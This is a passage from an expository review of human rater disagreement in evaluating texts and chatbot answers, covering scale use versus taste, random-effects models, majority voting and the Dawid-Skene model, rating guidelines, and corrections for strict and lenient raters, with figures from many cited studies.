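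The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity, also from 0 to 4. The other raters again supplied the reference. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower values for ordering. People aged 18 to 24 had the highest values when the researchers combined the two measures, possibly because they knew the slang in the comments best.

These group comparisons are a poor guide to individuals. In the image data, people agreed only slightly more with members of their own group than with outsiders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Black raters' agreement was 0.26 with one another and 0.23 with other raters, the largest gap for any ethnicity. East Asian raters agreed slightly less with one another than with everyone else. In the calibration study, demographics also explained only a small share of the differences in scale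 use. Both results suggest that balancing a panel by age, gender and ethnicity would leave most of the differences between its raters in place.

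## Do raters disagree about the text or only about the numbers?

If raters differ only in how they use the scale, a small correction for each rater is enough. If they value different things in a text, the correction has to depend on the text. Raters C and D would need this second kind of correction, because one liked short texts and the other liked long ones.

Statisticians can compare these possibilities by fitting two models and checking which one better predicts ratings it has not seen. The first gives each rater an offset that is the same for every text, called a random intercept. The second also gives each rater their own weights for the properties of a text, called random slopes. If length were the only property that mattered, the models would be:

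- intercepts only: rating = common weight × length + rater's offset
- intercepts and slopes: rating = (common weight + rater's adjustment) × length + rater's offset

If each rater has a random slope for length, a rater's total weight on length can be negative even if most people like long answers. "Random" means that the model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, so it pulls its estimates for someone with few ratings towards the average.

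### An experiment with sentence pairs

Gantt and colleagues compared the two models on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. In their first dataset, 507 people labelled sentence pairs as contradiction, neutral or entailment. In the second, 1,108 people answered on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. For one pair, raters judged whether "someone didn't think that something happened" implies "that person thought that thing didn't happen". The datasets contain 3,938 and 7,936 pairs, with ten answers per pair.

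All the models begin with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that converts a sentence pair into a list of numbers. A small neural network, called a head, then turns those numbers into an answer. The simplest model ignores who the rater is. The intercepts model uses one head for everyone, then adjusts its output for each rater's habits. In the first dataset, these habits are leanings towards each label. In the second, they are a shift up or down the scale and a tendency to answer near its ends. The slopes model gives each rater a separate head, so it can represent two people reading the same pair differently.

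The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. They split the data in four ways:

- at random
- by main verb, so that the test pairs contained only verbs the model had not seen in training
- by sentence structure, so that the test pairs contained only unfamiliar structures
- by rater, so that the test answers came only from unfamiliar people, whom the models treated as average raters

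They scored the models by accuracy for the labels and by rank correlation for the continuous scale, then rescaled the results. A score of 0 means the model does no better than giving the same answer to every pair. A score of 1 means it matches the best possible model that ignores the rater, which gives each pair its most common label or its mean rating. Only a model that uses information about the rater can score above 1.

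| Split | No rater terms | Intercepts | Intercepts and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 / 0.35 | 1.15 / 1.53 | 1.17 / 1.42 |
| New verbs | 0.92 / 0.23 | 1.13 / 1.53 | 1.13 / 1.42 |
| New structures | 0.83 / 0.27 | 1.05 / 1.53 | 0.82 / 1.41 |
| New raters | 0.91 / 0.31 | 0.98 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.05 |

In each cell, the first figure is for the labels and the second for the continuous scale. For raters included in the training data, the models with rater intercepts always scored above 1 and higher than the model without rater terms. Adding slopes raised the score only once, from 1.15 to 1.17, and that difference was not statistically significant. Gantt and colleagues conclude that the differences between these raters are probably shallow, and lie in how they use the answer options rather than in how they understand the sentences.

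The advantage disappeared with new raters. On the continuous scale, the intercepts model fell from 1.53 to 0.20, below the model that ignored raters. Learning some people's habits did not help it predict anyone else's. A team that hires new raters for each evaluation would therefore need some ratings from each person before it could correct for their habits.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers say slopes may have failed because a rater's own head can only use what RoBERTa passes on to it. If people interpret a sentence differently because of a feature that RoBERTa does not represent in a usable form, the slopes model cannot learn the difference. They suggest trying a different encoder, the part of the model that turns text into numbers.

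The small amount of data may be another reason. On average, each person gave about 78 labels in the first dataset and 72 ratings in the second. With the dimensions the paper reports, each rater's head has roughly 99,000 weights. The model pulls these heads towards a shared one, but about 60 training labels per person are still very few for learning how someone reads a sentence. The slopes model's poor score on new structures, 0.82 against 1.05 for intercepts, looks more like overfitting than evidence that everyone reads the sentences the same way.

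Intercepts and slopes also do not fully separate how raters use the numbers from what they think about the text. Someone who believes that a sentence "follows" only if it is absolutely certain will often choose "neutral", whatever the pair is about. The model records this as an offset, even though it reflects a real opinion about inference. A model may also record a wide spread of ratings as a slope, even if the person values the same things as everyone else.

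Finally, these sentences leave people very little to like or dislike. "Something happened" has no particular tone, and nobody needs it to solve a problem. The experiment is good evidence that raters can differ mainly in scale use when the task is this narrow, but it provides little evidence about how they differ when judging whether a chatbot's answer is good or harmful.

### Opposite preferences

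The threshold picture suggests a simpler test for such answers. If a rater thinks answer X is better than answer Y, their thresholds may lead them to give both the same score, but never to score Y higher. So if Ann scores X above Y and Ben scores Y above X, differences in how they use the scale cannot fully explain it. Either they disagree about the answers or at least one of them was careless or inconsistent.

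Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for raters who preferred different answers in two collections of paired chatbot answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted each rater's score for one answer from their score for the other, which cancels that rater's offset. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers directly. Raters favoured different answers, with at least one preference stronger than slight, in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs.

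The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

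In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers are 356 and 53 words long. People might plausibly disagree over that difference in length, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the raters. A single disagreement also doesn't show that a rater would object to another long answer.

People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. So before we attribute a disagreement to taste, we need to see the same preference across a rater's judgements of many texts.

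### Tastes that recur

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) searches for recurring preferences in PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people around the world rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. Up to four chatbots answered each prompt, and the same person rated all their answers.

With this design, the researchers could remove most differences in scale use. They compared answers only within a conversation, which cancels a person's leniency or severity. They also divided each person's ratings by that person's usual spread, which adjusts for centrality and extremity. They then estimated how strongly people rewarded each of twelve properties of an answer, such as its word count or the number of phrases typical of a refusal.

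On average, length affected scores most. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points, other things being equal. The equivalent figures were 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers.

People's weights varied a good deal around these averages. In units of a person's usual spread, the weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, and about one in six gives length a weight of 0.40 or more. The differences between people were statistically clear for five of the twelve properties. After length, the largest were for refusals (a standard deviation of 0.12), coherence (0.10), the density of numbers and names (0.09), and lists and headings (0.08).

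People's written comments support the finding about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. But people's general priorities, such as how much they valued factuality or creativity relative to other qualities, did not predict how much they rewarded length.

The study's data are enough to estimate how much people differ, but not to reliably identify what each person likes. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights separately from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that so little data would produce a correlation close to zero even if the differences were real. For most properties, the weights also varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between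 people. The evidence that people differ consistently in the weight they give to length depends on the statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that there were no such differences.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied choices between answers, so raters could not differ in how they used a scale. Their software finds properties on which paired answers often differ, and a language model describes each property in words. For the Community Alignment dataset, they then fitted random slopes to one property at a time. This requires only one slope per rater for each property, far fewer than the thousands of weights in each of Gantt and colleagues' heads.

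Raters disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Their slopes for this property had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive property, whether a requested draft came as prose or as an outline or template. Using paragraphs instead of lists reduced an answer's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. As with raters C and D, no offset could represent this difference.

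The study gives figures for tone and confidence across whole datasets. Among Reddit users, definitive answers and informal language raised a response's chance of winning by 8 and 7 points, respectively. In PRISM, definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points and a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9. The topics also differed, so these comparisons do not isolate differences between people. PRISM asked many of its participants to discuss values or controversial subjects, where a definitive opinion may be less welcome than in advice on Reddit.

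Personal tastes seem to matter less than shared ones, at least with current methods. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. A model trained on everyone's earlier preferences scored 4.33 points out of 100 higher than the original model. A model that also learned from each person's own preferences scored 5.78 points higher than the original, so the personal part added about 1.5 points. Personal tastes matter at least this much, since the model had only a few conversations per person to learn from.

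### A conversation that 104 people rated

Judgements of harm depend on raters' values as well as on how they use the scale. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one, the person proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies enthusiastically that it will be there when the person returns.

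Of the 104 people who rated this conversation, all in the United States, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the gap. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the conversation had been picked in advance. But the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

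The gap could still come from severity if Black raters called more conversations unsafe regardless of content. Homan and colleagues looked for such patterns with multilevel models, which have an offset for each rater and each conversation as well as effects for race, gender, age and education. Race on its own had no clear effect on the ratings, so the gap on the lynching conversation probably has more to do with its content than with a general difference in severity.

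Race did matter in combination with other characteristics. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose an answer other than "safe". The results for Indigenous raters come from only ten people. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% to 53% between conversations that experts considered harmless and those they considered extremely harmful, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with no difference.

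The researchers also tried a version of the model with random slopes, which let each rater respond differently to the experts' harm grades. Unlike in Gantt and colleagues' experiment, the slopes improved predictions, and by more than the combinations of race with other characteristics did. But the improvement was small, with the share of variance explained rising from 0.550 to 0.552. Some of these slopes may also reflect scale use, because a rater who prefers "unsure" to "unsafe" will seem less sensitive to harm.

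The way the study combined answers may have exaggerated the disagreement between raters. Each rater answered 16 to 24 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole conversation count as unsafe for that rater. Two raters who agreed on all but one question could therefore end up with opposite verdicts.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

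### When criteria blur

Separate scores for accuracy, length and tone should show which one lowers a rater's overall rating, but only if the rater can judge each criterion independently of the others.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked online workers to check chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. They deliberately paired some answers with the wrong prompt. This made the answers irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that first impressions influenced these judgements, much as in the halo effect.

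In a second experiment, the researchers told chatbots to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the workers. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and missed more of them when the wording was assertive.

The study combined several people's answers and found that assertive wording pushed the result in one direction, which is a bias the raters share rather than a difference between them. Raters could agree perfectly about a confident answer and all miss the same mistake. Offsets and slopes would not reveal the problem, because the raters would all share the mistake, and adding more raters of the same kind would not fix it.

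Experts can also fail to keep criteria separate. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the scores three experts gave 1,700 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using a rank correlation to measure agreement. If the experts kept the criteria separate, two experts' scores for coherence should agree more closely than one expert's scores for coherence and relevance.

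Two experts' scores for the same quality usually correlated more strongly than one expert's scores for two different qualities, but there were exceptions. The first expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.71, while the first and third experts' scores for coherence correlated at 0.69. Fluency was worse, since no two experts' scores for it correlated at more than 0.63, while the first expert's scores for fluency and relevance correlated at 0.65.

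Much of the overlap between the criteria is shared across experts, since the second expert's scores for coherence correlated at 0.74 with the first expert's scores for relevance. A halo effect personal to each expert would produce overlap within one expert's scores but not between experts. Either the experts all mixed up the two criteria, or the coherent summaries really were more relevant. A statistical model with four separate but strongly related criteria fitted the scores well, so the experts did make some distinction.

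When raters don't keep criteria separate, it is also harder to tell severity from taste. A rater who dislikes long answers may give them lower scores for accuracy and tone too, so low scores on every question are weak evidence that a rater is simply strict.

### Which tasks lean which way

Even in aesthetic judgements, raters' scores can differ much more than their opinions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Yet each rater's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.71 and 0.87. When people compared pairs instead of giving scores, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Modelling an offset and a stretch for each rater would remove much of the disagreement in a task like this.

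Correcting for severity would remove less when trained raters judge how appropriate a language learner's replies are. In the human ratings that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* analyses, the replies account for 62% of the variance and the raters' severity for 10%. The other 28% comes from raters' reactions to particular replies and from random error, which the analysis does not separate. Correcting for severity would therefore remove only about a quarter of the variance due to raters and error.

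For simple inference judgements, an offset for each rater is probably enough. General ratings of chatbot answers also need a few weights for each rater, starting with length and the use of lists, if each rater has scored enough answers to estimate them. Microsoft's question about overall satisfaction probably needs the same kind of model. A model of safety ratings must also account for the subject of the conversation. An offset for each rater, or for each racial group, would make the same adjustment to the lynching conversation as to any other, and would miss most of the gap between Black and White raters.

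## Why is disagreement so often treated as noise, and when is that right?

Most projects merge raters' answers into one label before anyone studies the differences, so they never have to choose between an offset and a slope for each rater. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers collected labels between 2020 and 2025, narrowing 30,897 records from seven leading conferences to 3,042. They argue that the usual practice treats disagreement as technical noise, and they call the result a "consensus trap". But there are good reasons to merge answers, and for some tasks merging is right.

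### Why merge the answers?

Suppose a text has a true score, and each rater's answer is that score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the mean of n answers has error variance σ²/n. Using nine raters instead of one therefore cuts the typical error to a third.

Majority voting does something similar for labels by keeping the most common answer for each text. If raters choose independently between two labels and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of fifteen 95%.

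Both calculations depend on raters' errors being independent. If most raters get a text wrong for the same reason, such as the assertive wording in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Another reason to merge ratings is to train a model, because a standard classifier learns from examples that each have one correct answer. Some products also need to apply a single standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media company, whose moderation system has to follow the company's content policy whatever individual moderators believe.

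Low agreement can also be a sign of bad work. If two people often disagree about whether a photo contains a bird, at least one of them is probably careless, or the instructions are unclear. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticizes merging labels but uses this same question as an example of when a majority vote makes sense.

### Weighing the votes

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that takes account of how each rater tends to err, which they applied to anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe it as follows:

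- each item has one true category, which nobody observes
- πₖ is the share of items whose true category is k
- θⱼ(k, m) is the probability that rater j answers m when the true category is k

The θ values for one rater form a table called an error matrix. The model treats the raters' answers as independent once the true category is fixed. If the raters answer y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability that the true category is k is therefore proportional to:

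πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Suppose half of all texts are good and half are poor, and three raters have these habits:

| Rater | Calls a good text "good" | Calls a poor text "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 10% |
| Eli | 90% | 60% |
| Finn | 90% | 60% |

Dana calls a text "poor", and Eli and Finn call it "good", so a majority vote makes it good. In the model, the probability that a text is good and gets these three ratings is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405. The probability that it is poor and gets them is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.162, which is four times as high, so the text is poor with a probability of 80%. Eli and Finn call most texts "good", so their votes carry little information.

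Nobody knows the error matrices in advance, so the usual method takes the raters' votes as provisional labels and estimates each rater's error matrix from them. It then revises the labels using the matrices and repeats both steps until the results settle. This takes a lot of data. On a scale of 1 to 4, each error matrix contains 12 numbers to estimate, but the raters in the Microsoft study scored only about 31 conversations each. Pullin and colleagues also describe a version that generally predicts better because it pulls each rater's matrix towards a shared pattern.

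### Where the one true label comes in

A majority vote discards the minority's answers. Dawid and Skene's model keeps them, but only as evidence about a true category that is the same for everyone. Suppose 100 people rate a text sincerely, and 60 call it good and 40 call it poor. If the model assumes each rater is right 60% of the time, the odds that the text is good are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to "good" even though 40% of the raters disagree, and more raters in the same proportions would push that probability even higher.

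Raters C and D, who have opposite tastes in length, are a harder case. If a panel has two raters like C and one like D, the model will normally treat the majority's taste as the truth. It can then predict every one of D's scores, because D's error matrix is exactly reversed, but it still counts them all as errors.

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to account for differences in difficulty between items. It also rules out "adversarial" raters, who are more likely to be wrong than right. With that restriction, the model could at best describe D as a spammer, the paper's term for someone whose ratings don't depend on the item, even though D's ratings depend entirely on the text.

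One of Han and colleagues' own examples suits the model much better. Five dentists examined thousands of X-rays for caries, an early stage of tooth decay, and differed dramatically in how often they reported it. A patient wants to know whether the tooth is decayed, so it makes sense to correct for the dentists' reporting habits. But even here, the researchers describe the line between caries and no caries as subjective.

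They also reject the idea that training needs a single label for each item. They think the worst way to train a classifier is to pick the best label for each item, whether by majority vote or from the model, because this throws away the uncertainty. It is better to weight the labels by their probabilities, so that Dana, Eli and Finn's text counts as 80% poor and 20% good. These weights are still probabilities that each label is the one true answer, not the shares of people who hold each opinion.

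### What two recent studies removed

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, collected ratings of answers that 31 language models gave to 90 questions and tasks about Korea. Two people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and a sample answer worth a 5, and they had to justify their scores. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, scores one point apart 30.7%, and scores further apart 17.1%. The researchers counted one-point differences as agreement and averaged the two scores, but excluded answers with larger gaps.

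By this definition the raters agreed 83% of the time, but two people picking scores at random would agree 52% of the time. Averaging a 4 and a 5 also hides a difference that may be real. Son and colleagues think these small gaps probably reflect the subjective nature of the task.

The researchers had better reason to suspect the larger gaps. These often involved raters who gave many answers the same score very quickly, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer, when the average was about 150. Timing is useful evidence of carelessness because it doesn't depend on whether other raters agree. But they excluded every answer with a large gap, even when the timing wasn't suspicious, so they also lost careful raters' scores for answers that a careless rater had scored.

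Raters agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best, so the exclusions probably removed more good answers than bad ones. Son and colleagues then used the remaining answers to test LLM judges. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the 20 models on this task, came within half a point of the human score 61% of the time. That figure covers only answers on which people roughly agreed, and it would probably be lower for the excluded answers.

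Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) removed a rater instead. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six colleagues compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer in each or calling a tie. One of them agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (.49 against .56), so the researchers left out that person's judgments. The remaining five still agreed only moderately, at .47 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

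When raters differ in how much they agree with the others, removing the one who agrees least always raises the average agreement between pairs of raters. The rise is therefore no evidence that this rater was careless. A better test would be to have all six raters judge some pairs of items twice and see whether the dissenter was consistent.

The disagreements among the remaining five suggest another explanation. In 63% of these disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well. Two people may both slightly prefer the same answer but have different thresholds for calling it better. The sixth person may also have had a different threshold, had different tastes, or paid little attention. We can't tell which, because Casu and colleagues did not ask for reasons, which they thought was too much to expect of unpaid volunteers.

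The exclusion seems to have had little effect on the researchers' main comparison, which scored each LLM judge against each of the five people's answers separately. When they put the sixth person back, the best judge still ranked first on the pairs where both the judge and the person chose a side, although the middle of the ranking changed.

### The case against merging

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that disagreement contains information about the text. Their raters read sentences and chose how two medical terms, such as "antibiotics" and "typhus", were related. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Another said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some raters chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". A majority vote would give each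 sentence a single label and hide that only the first is clear.

They also dispute that higher agreement means better labels. One widely used set of guidelines told raters to treat geographical relations as permanent, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington from a sentence about her getting away from it. Such a rule makes raters agree on an answer that some of them may think is wrong.

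Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. They were also more likely than lay raters to mark a relation that the sentence did not express, because they knew it to be true. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper from the same line of research, adds that many projects use too few raters to capture the range of opinion. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence.

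Aroyo and Welty go too far in claiming that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Whether antibiotics cure typhus is not a matter of opinion, even if people can reasonably disagree about what a sentence implies. Their own method allows for bad raters. It first sets aside the least clear sentences, then flags anyone who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other individual rater. This rule would protect someone like D if another rater on the panel had the same taste, but it would not protect a lone dissenter on a panel of six.

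One alternative to a single label is a count of how many people chose each answer. This count preserves disagreement, but like any score that doesn't depend on who the rater is, it cannot predict which answer a given person will choose.

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) object to a proposal by some researchers to test models only on items about which people agree. They argue that this improves scores by hiding the difficult part of the task. They point out that researchers who evaluate machine translation have long accepted several correct translations of the same sentence, and they see no reason to treat the interpretation of a sentence differently.

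They trace disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the items, and the circumstances in which someone answers, much like the split of variance into rater, text and occasion. These circumstances include lapses of attention. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that researchers should not remove noise from datasets, since a lapse of attention gives no information about the text or the rater's views.

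They also cite a 2021 competition with five datasets of text and images. In nearly all cases, the models that accounted for noise and disagreement were best at predicting how people's answers were distributed. This is further evidence that training does not require a single label, though the measure favours models that learn the whole distribution.

Unlike the other two papers, Plank's distinguishes plausible differences between labels, which she calls *human label variation*, from errors, which have causes such as lapses of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that only one side can be right. For example, when someone is asked if everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", one rater may reasonably take the reply as a yes and another as a no.

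Plank assumes in her definition that raters usually give their best judgement, but the labels alone do not show whether they did. She calls separating errors from real variation an important and largely overlooked problem.

### Asking raters to check their answers

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng, Plank and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, as in Gantt and colleagues' first dataset. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

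In one pair, according to the first sentence, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted their reasons. A third chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this reason. The fourth chose "entailment", but none of the raters, including the fourth, accepted the reason for it in the second round.

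The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. "Contradiction" is therefore an error in this example, even though two of the other raters accepted the reason. By this definition, 129 (about 15%) of the 878 different labels the pairs received were errors.

| Labels included | Agreement | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose reasons the rater still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
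| Those whose reasons at least two of the other three accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is the best evidence here for the noise view, because it comes from raters withdrawing their own answers. Some of what looked like variation was error. But the pairs still had 1.5 labels on average after the raters checked their own work, so much of the variation was not error, at least in the raters' opinion.

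The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence, because removing the labels that most other raters reject is a kind of majority vote. It would raise agreement even if every rejected label reflected a considered opinion.

The 0.50 may also overstate the effect of errors. The raters saw everyone's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their answers because another reading persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake. A comparison group in which raters checked only their own reasons would help separate these explanations. The figure could also be too low, because the method misses mistakes that raters repeat.

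The study also tested the assumption that unpopular answers are mistakes. Each sentence pair already had labels from 100 online workers. Of the 100 labels that the fewest workers had chosen, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random sample of 100. Unpopularity is therefore a useful warning sign, but deleting those 100 labels would also have removed 65 that at least one rater still defended.

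These proportions may not apply to ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on. The task is also much narrower than rating satisfaction with a chatbot, but the same procedure would work there. A researcher could ask Ann a month later whether she stands by the 2 she gave the firewall answer and why she gave it.

### Whose standard should raters apply?

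Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide before collecting labels whether they want raters to apply a shared standard or their own. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, all raters follow one view that is set out in detail. Under *descriptive* guidelines, raters give their own views, as in an opinion survey. Many projects follow neither approach clearly, so their labels represent neither a consistent policy nor an interpretable range of opinion.

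To compare the approaches, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The values in the last column of the table are corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Same label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
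| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group shows that asking for an objective judgement is not enough. Without detailed rules, people seem to have fallen back on their own views. The second group shows that guidelines can remove most disagreement even on a subject as contested as hate speech. That agreement does not show that the guidelines are right, because people can agree on a bad rule, as in Aroyo and Welty's Washington example.

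When guidelines are prescriptive, disagreement means that either a rater has misapplied them or they do not settle the case, and either fault should be fixed. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model can help when raters misapply the guidelines, but unclear guidelines need rewriting. Raters in the Korean study had a scoring guide and a sample answer, so it was reasonable to treat a gap of two points or more as a problem. A third rater or a clearer guide would have addressed it without losing the answer being scored.

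When guidelines are descriptive, a rater's disagreement with others is not evidence of error. Raters can still misread a text or press the wrong button, but showing this takes other evidence, such as implausibly short working times or scores that the rater later contradicts or withdraws. By this standard, Casu and colleagues did not have enough evidence to drop their sixth rater, since each rater had to decide for themselves how much better one answer had to be to avoid a tie.

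One questionnaire can include both questions where disagreement suggests a mistake and questions where it doesn't. Microsoft's conciseness question defined each score, so a rater who gives a 4 to a conversation full of padding has probably made a mistake. Raters decided for themselves what the scores on the satisfaction question meant, so a 2 and a 4 can both be correct.

Averaging those answers is still reasonable if the goal is only to learn how satisfied people are overall, but the panel has to represent those people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of opinion on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, but each Microsoft conversation had three.

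## Can scores be corrected for strict and lenient raters?

If raters agree about the texts and differ only in severity, subtracting each rater's average from their own scores removes the difference. Raters A and B agreed about which texts were good, but A gave good texts a 4 and poor texts a 3, while B gave them a 2 and a 1. A's average is 3.5 and B's is 1.5, so after the subtraction every good text gets +0.5 and every poor one gets −0.5 from both raters.

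Subtracting each rater's average only works if both raters saw equally good texts. In the earlier example of uneven assignment, A supplied 80% of the ratings for a chatbot that wrote only poor texts and 20% for one that wrote only good texts, and the poor chatbot wrongly had the higher raw average, 2.6 to 2.4. Because A saw mostly poor texts and B mostly good ones, A's average falls to 3.2 and B's rises to 1.8. After we subtract these averages, the good chatbot leads by 0.64 points. The order is now right, but both raters score good texts 1 point above poor ones, so the correction has removed about a third of the gap. If A had rated only the poor chatbot and B only the good one, it would have removed the whole gap.

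We can avoid this by estimating the chatbots' quality and the raters' severity together. Such a model compares the chatbots within each rater's scores, where the gap is always 1 point, so it recovers the full gap. This works only if at least some raters have scored both chatbots.

A rater's average is also uncertain. Chance moves the averages in the Microsoft study by about 0.15 points, while real severity varied by 0.24 points in the grey-circle study. If severity varies as much in chatbot ratings, subtracting each rater's average removes more error than it adds, but with fewer than about a dozen ratings per rater, it would add more error than it removes. Random intercepts reduce this risk because they adjust less for raters with few ratings.

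Conference reviewers often score only a few papers each. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, who helped run the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012. His team tried adjusting for differences between reviewers and generally found it "significantly harmful".

### Standardising

Subtracting an average does nothing about centrality or extremity. Standardising also divides by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread their scores:

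z = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

A z of 1 means a text scored one standard deviation above that rater's average. The method needs enough ratings to estimate both the rater's average and spread, and it fails for a rater who gives every text the same score. It also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size.

Riley and colleagues compared standardising with other corrections in their simulated translation studies. One alternative multiplied each rater's scores so that all raters had the same average. Another also gave more weight to raters who had marked more errors, on the theory that they had missed fewer. Standardising gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was often modest when the workload was balanced and one rater scored every translation of a document. It helped much more when a few raters did most of the work, or when different raters scored translations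 of the same document. They only "weakly" recommend standardising, because it helps most in studies that ignore their other advice. They also note that a method could be stable but inaccurate, giving the same wrong ranking every time.

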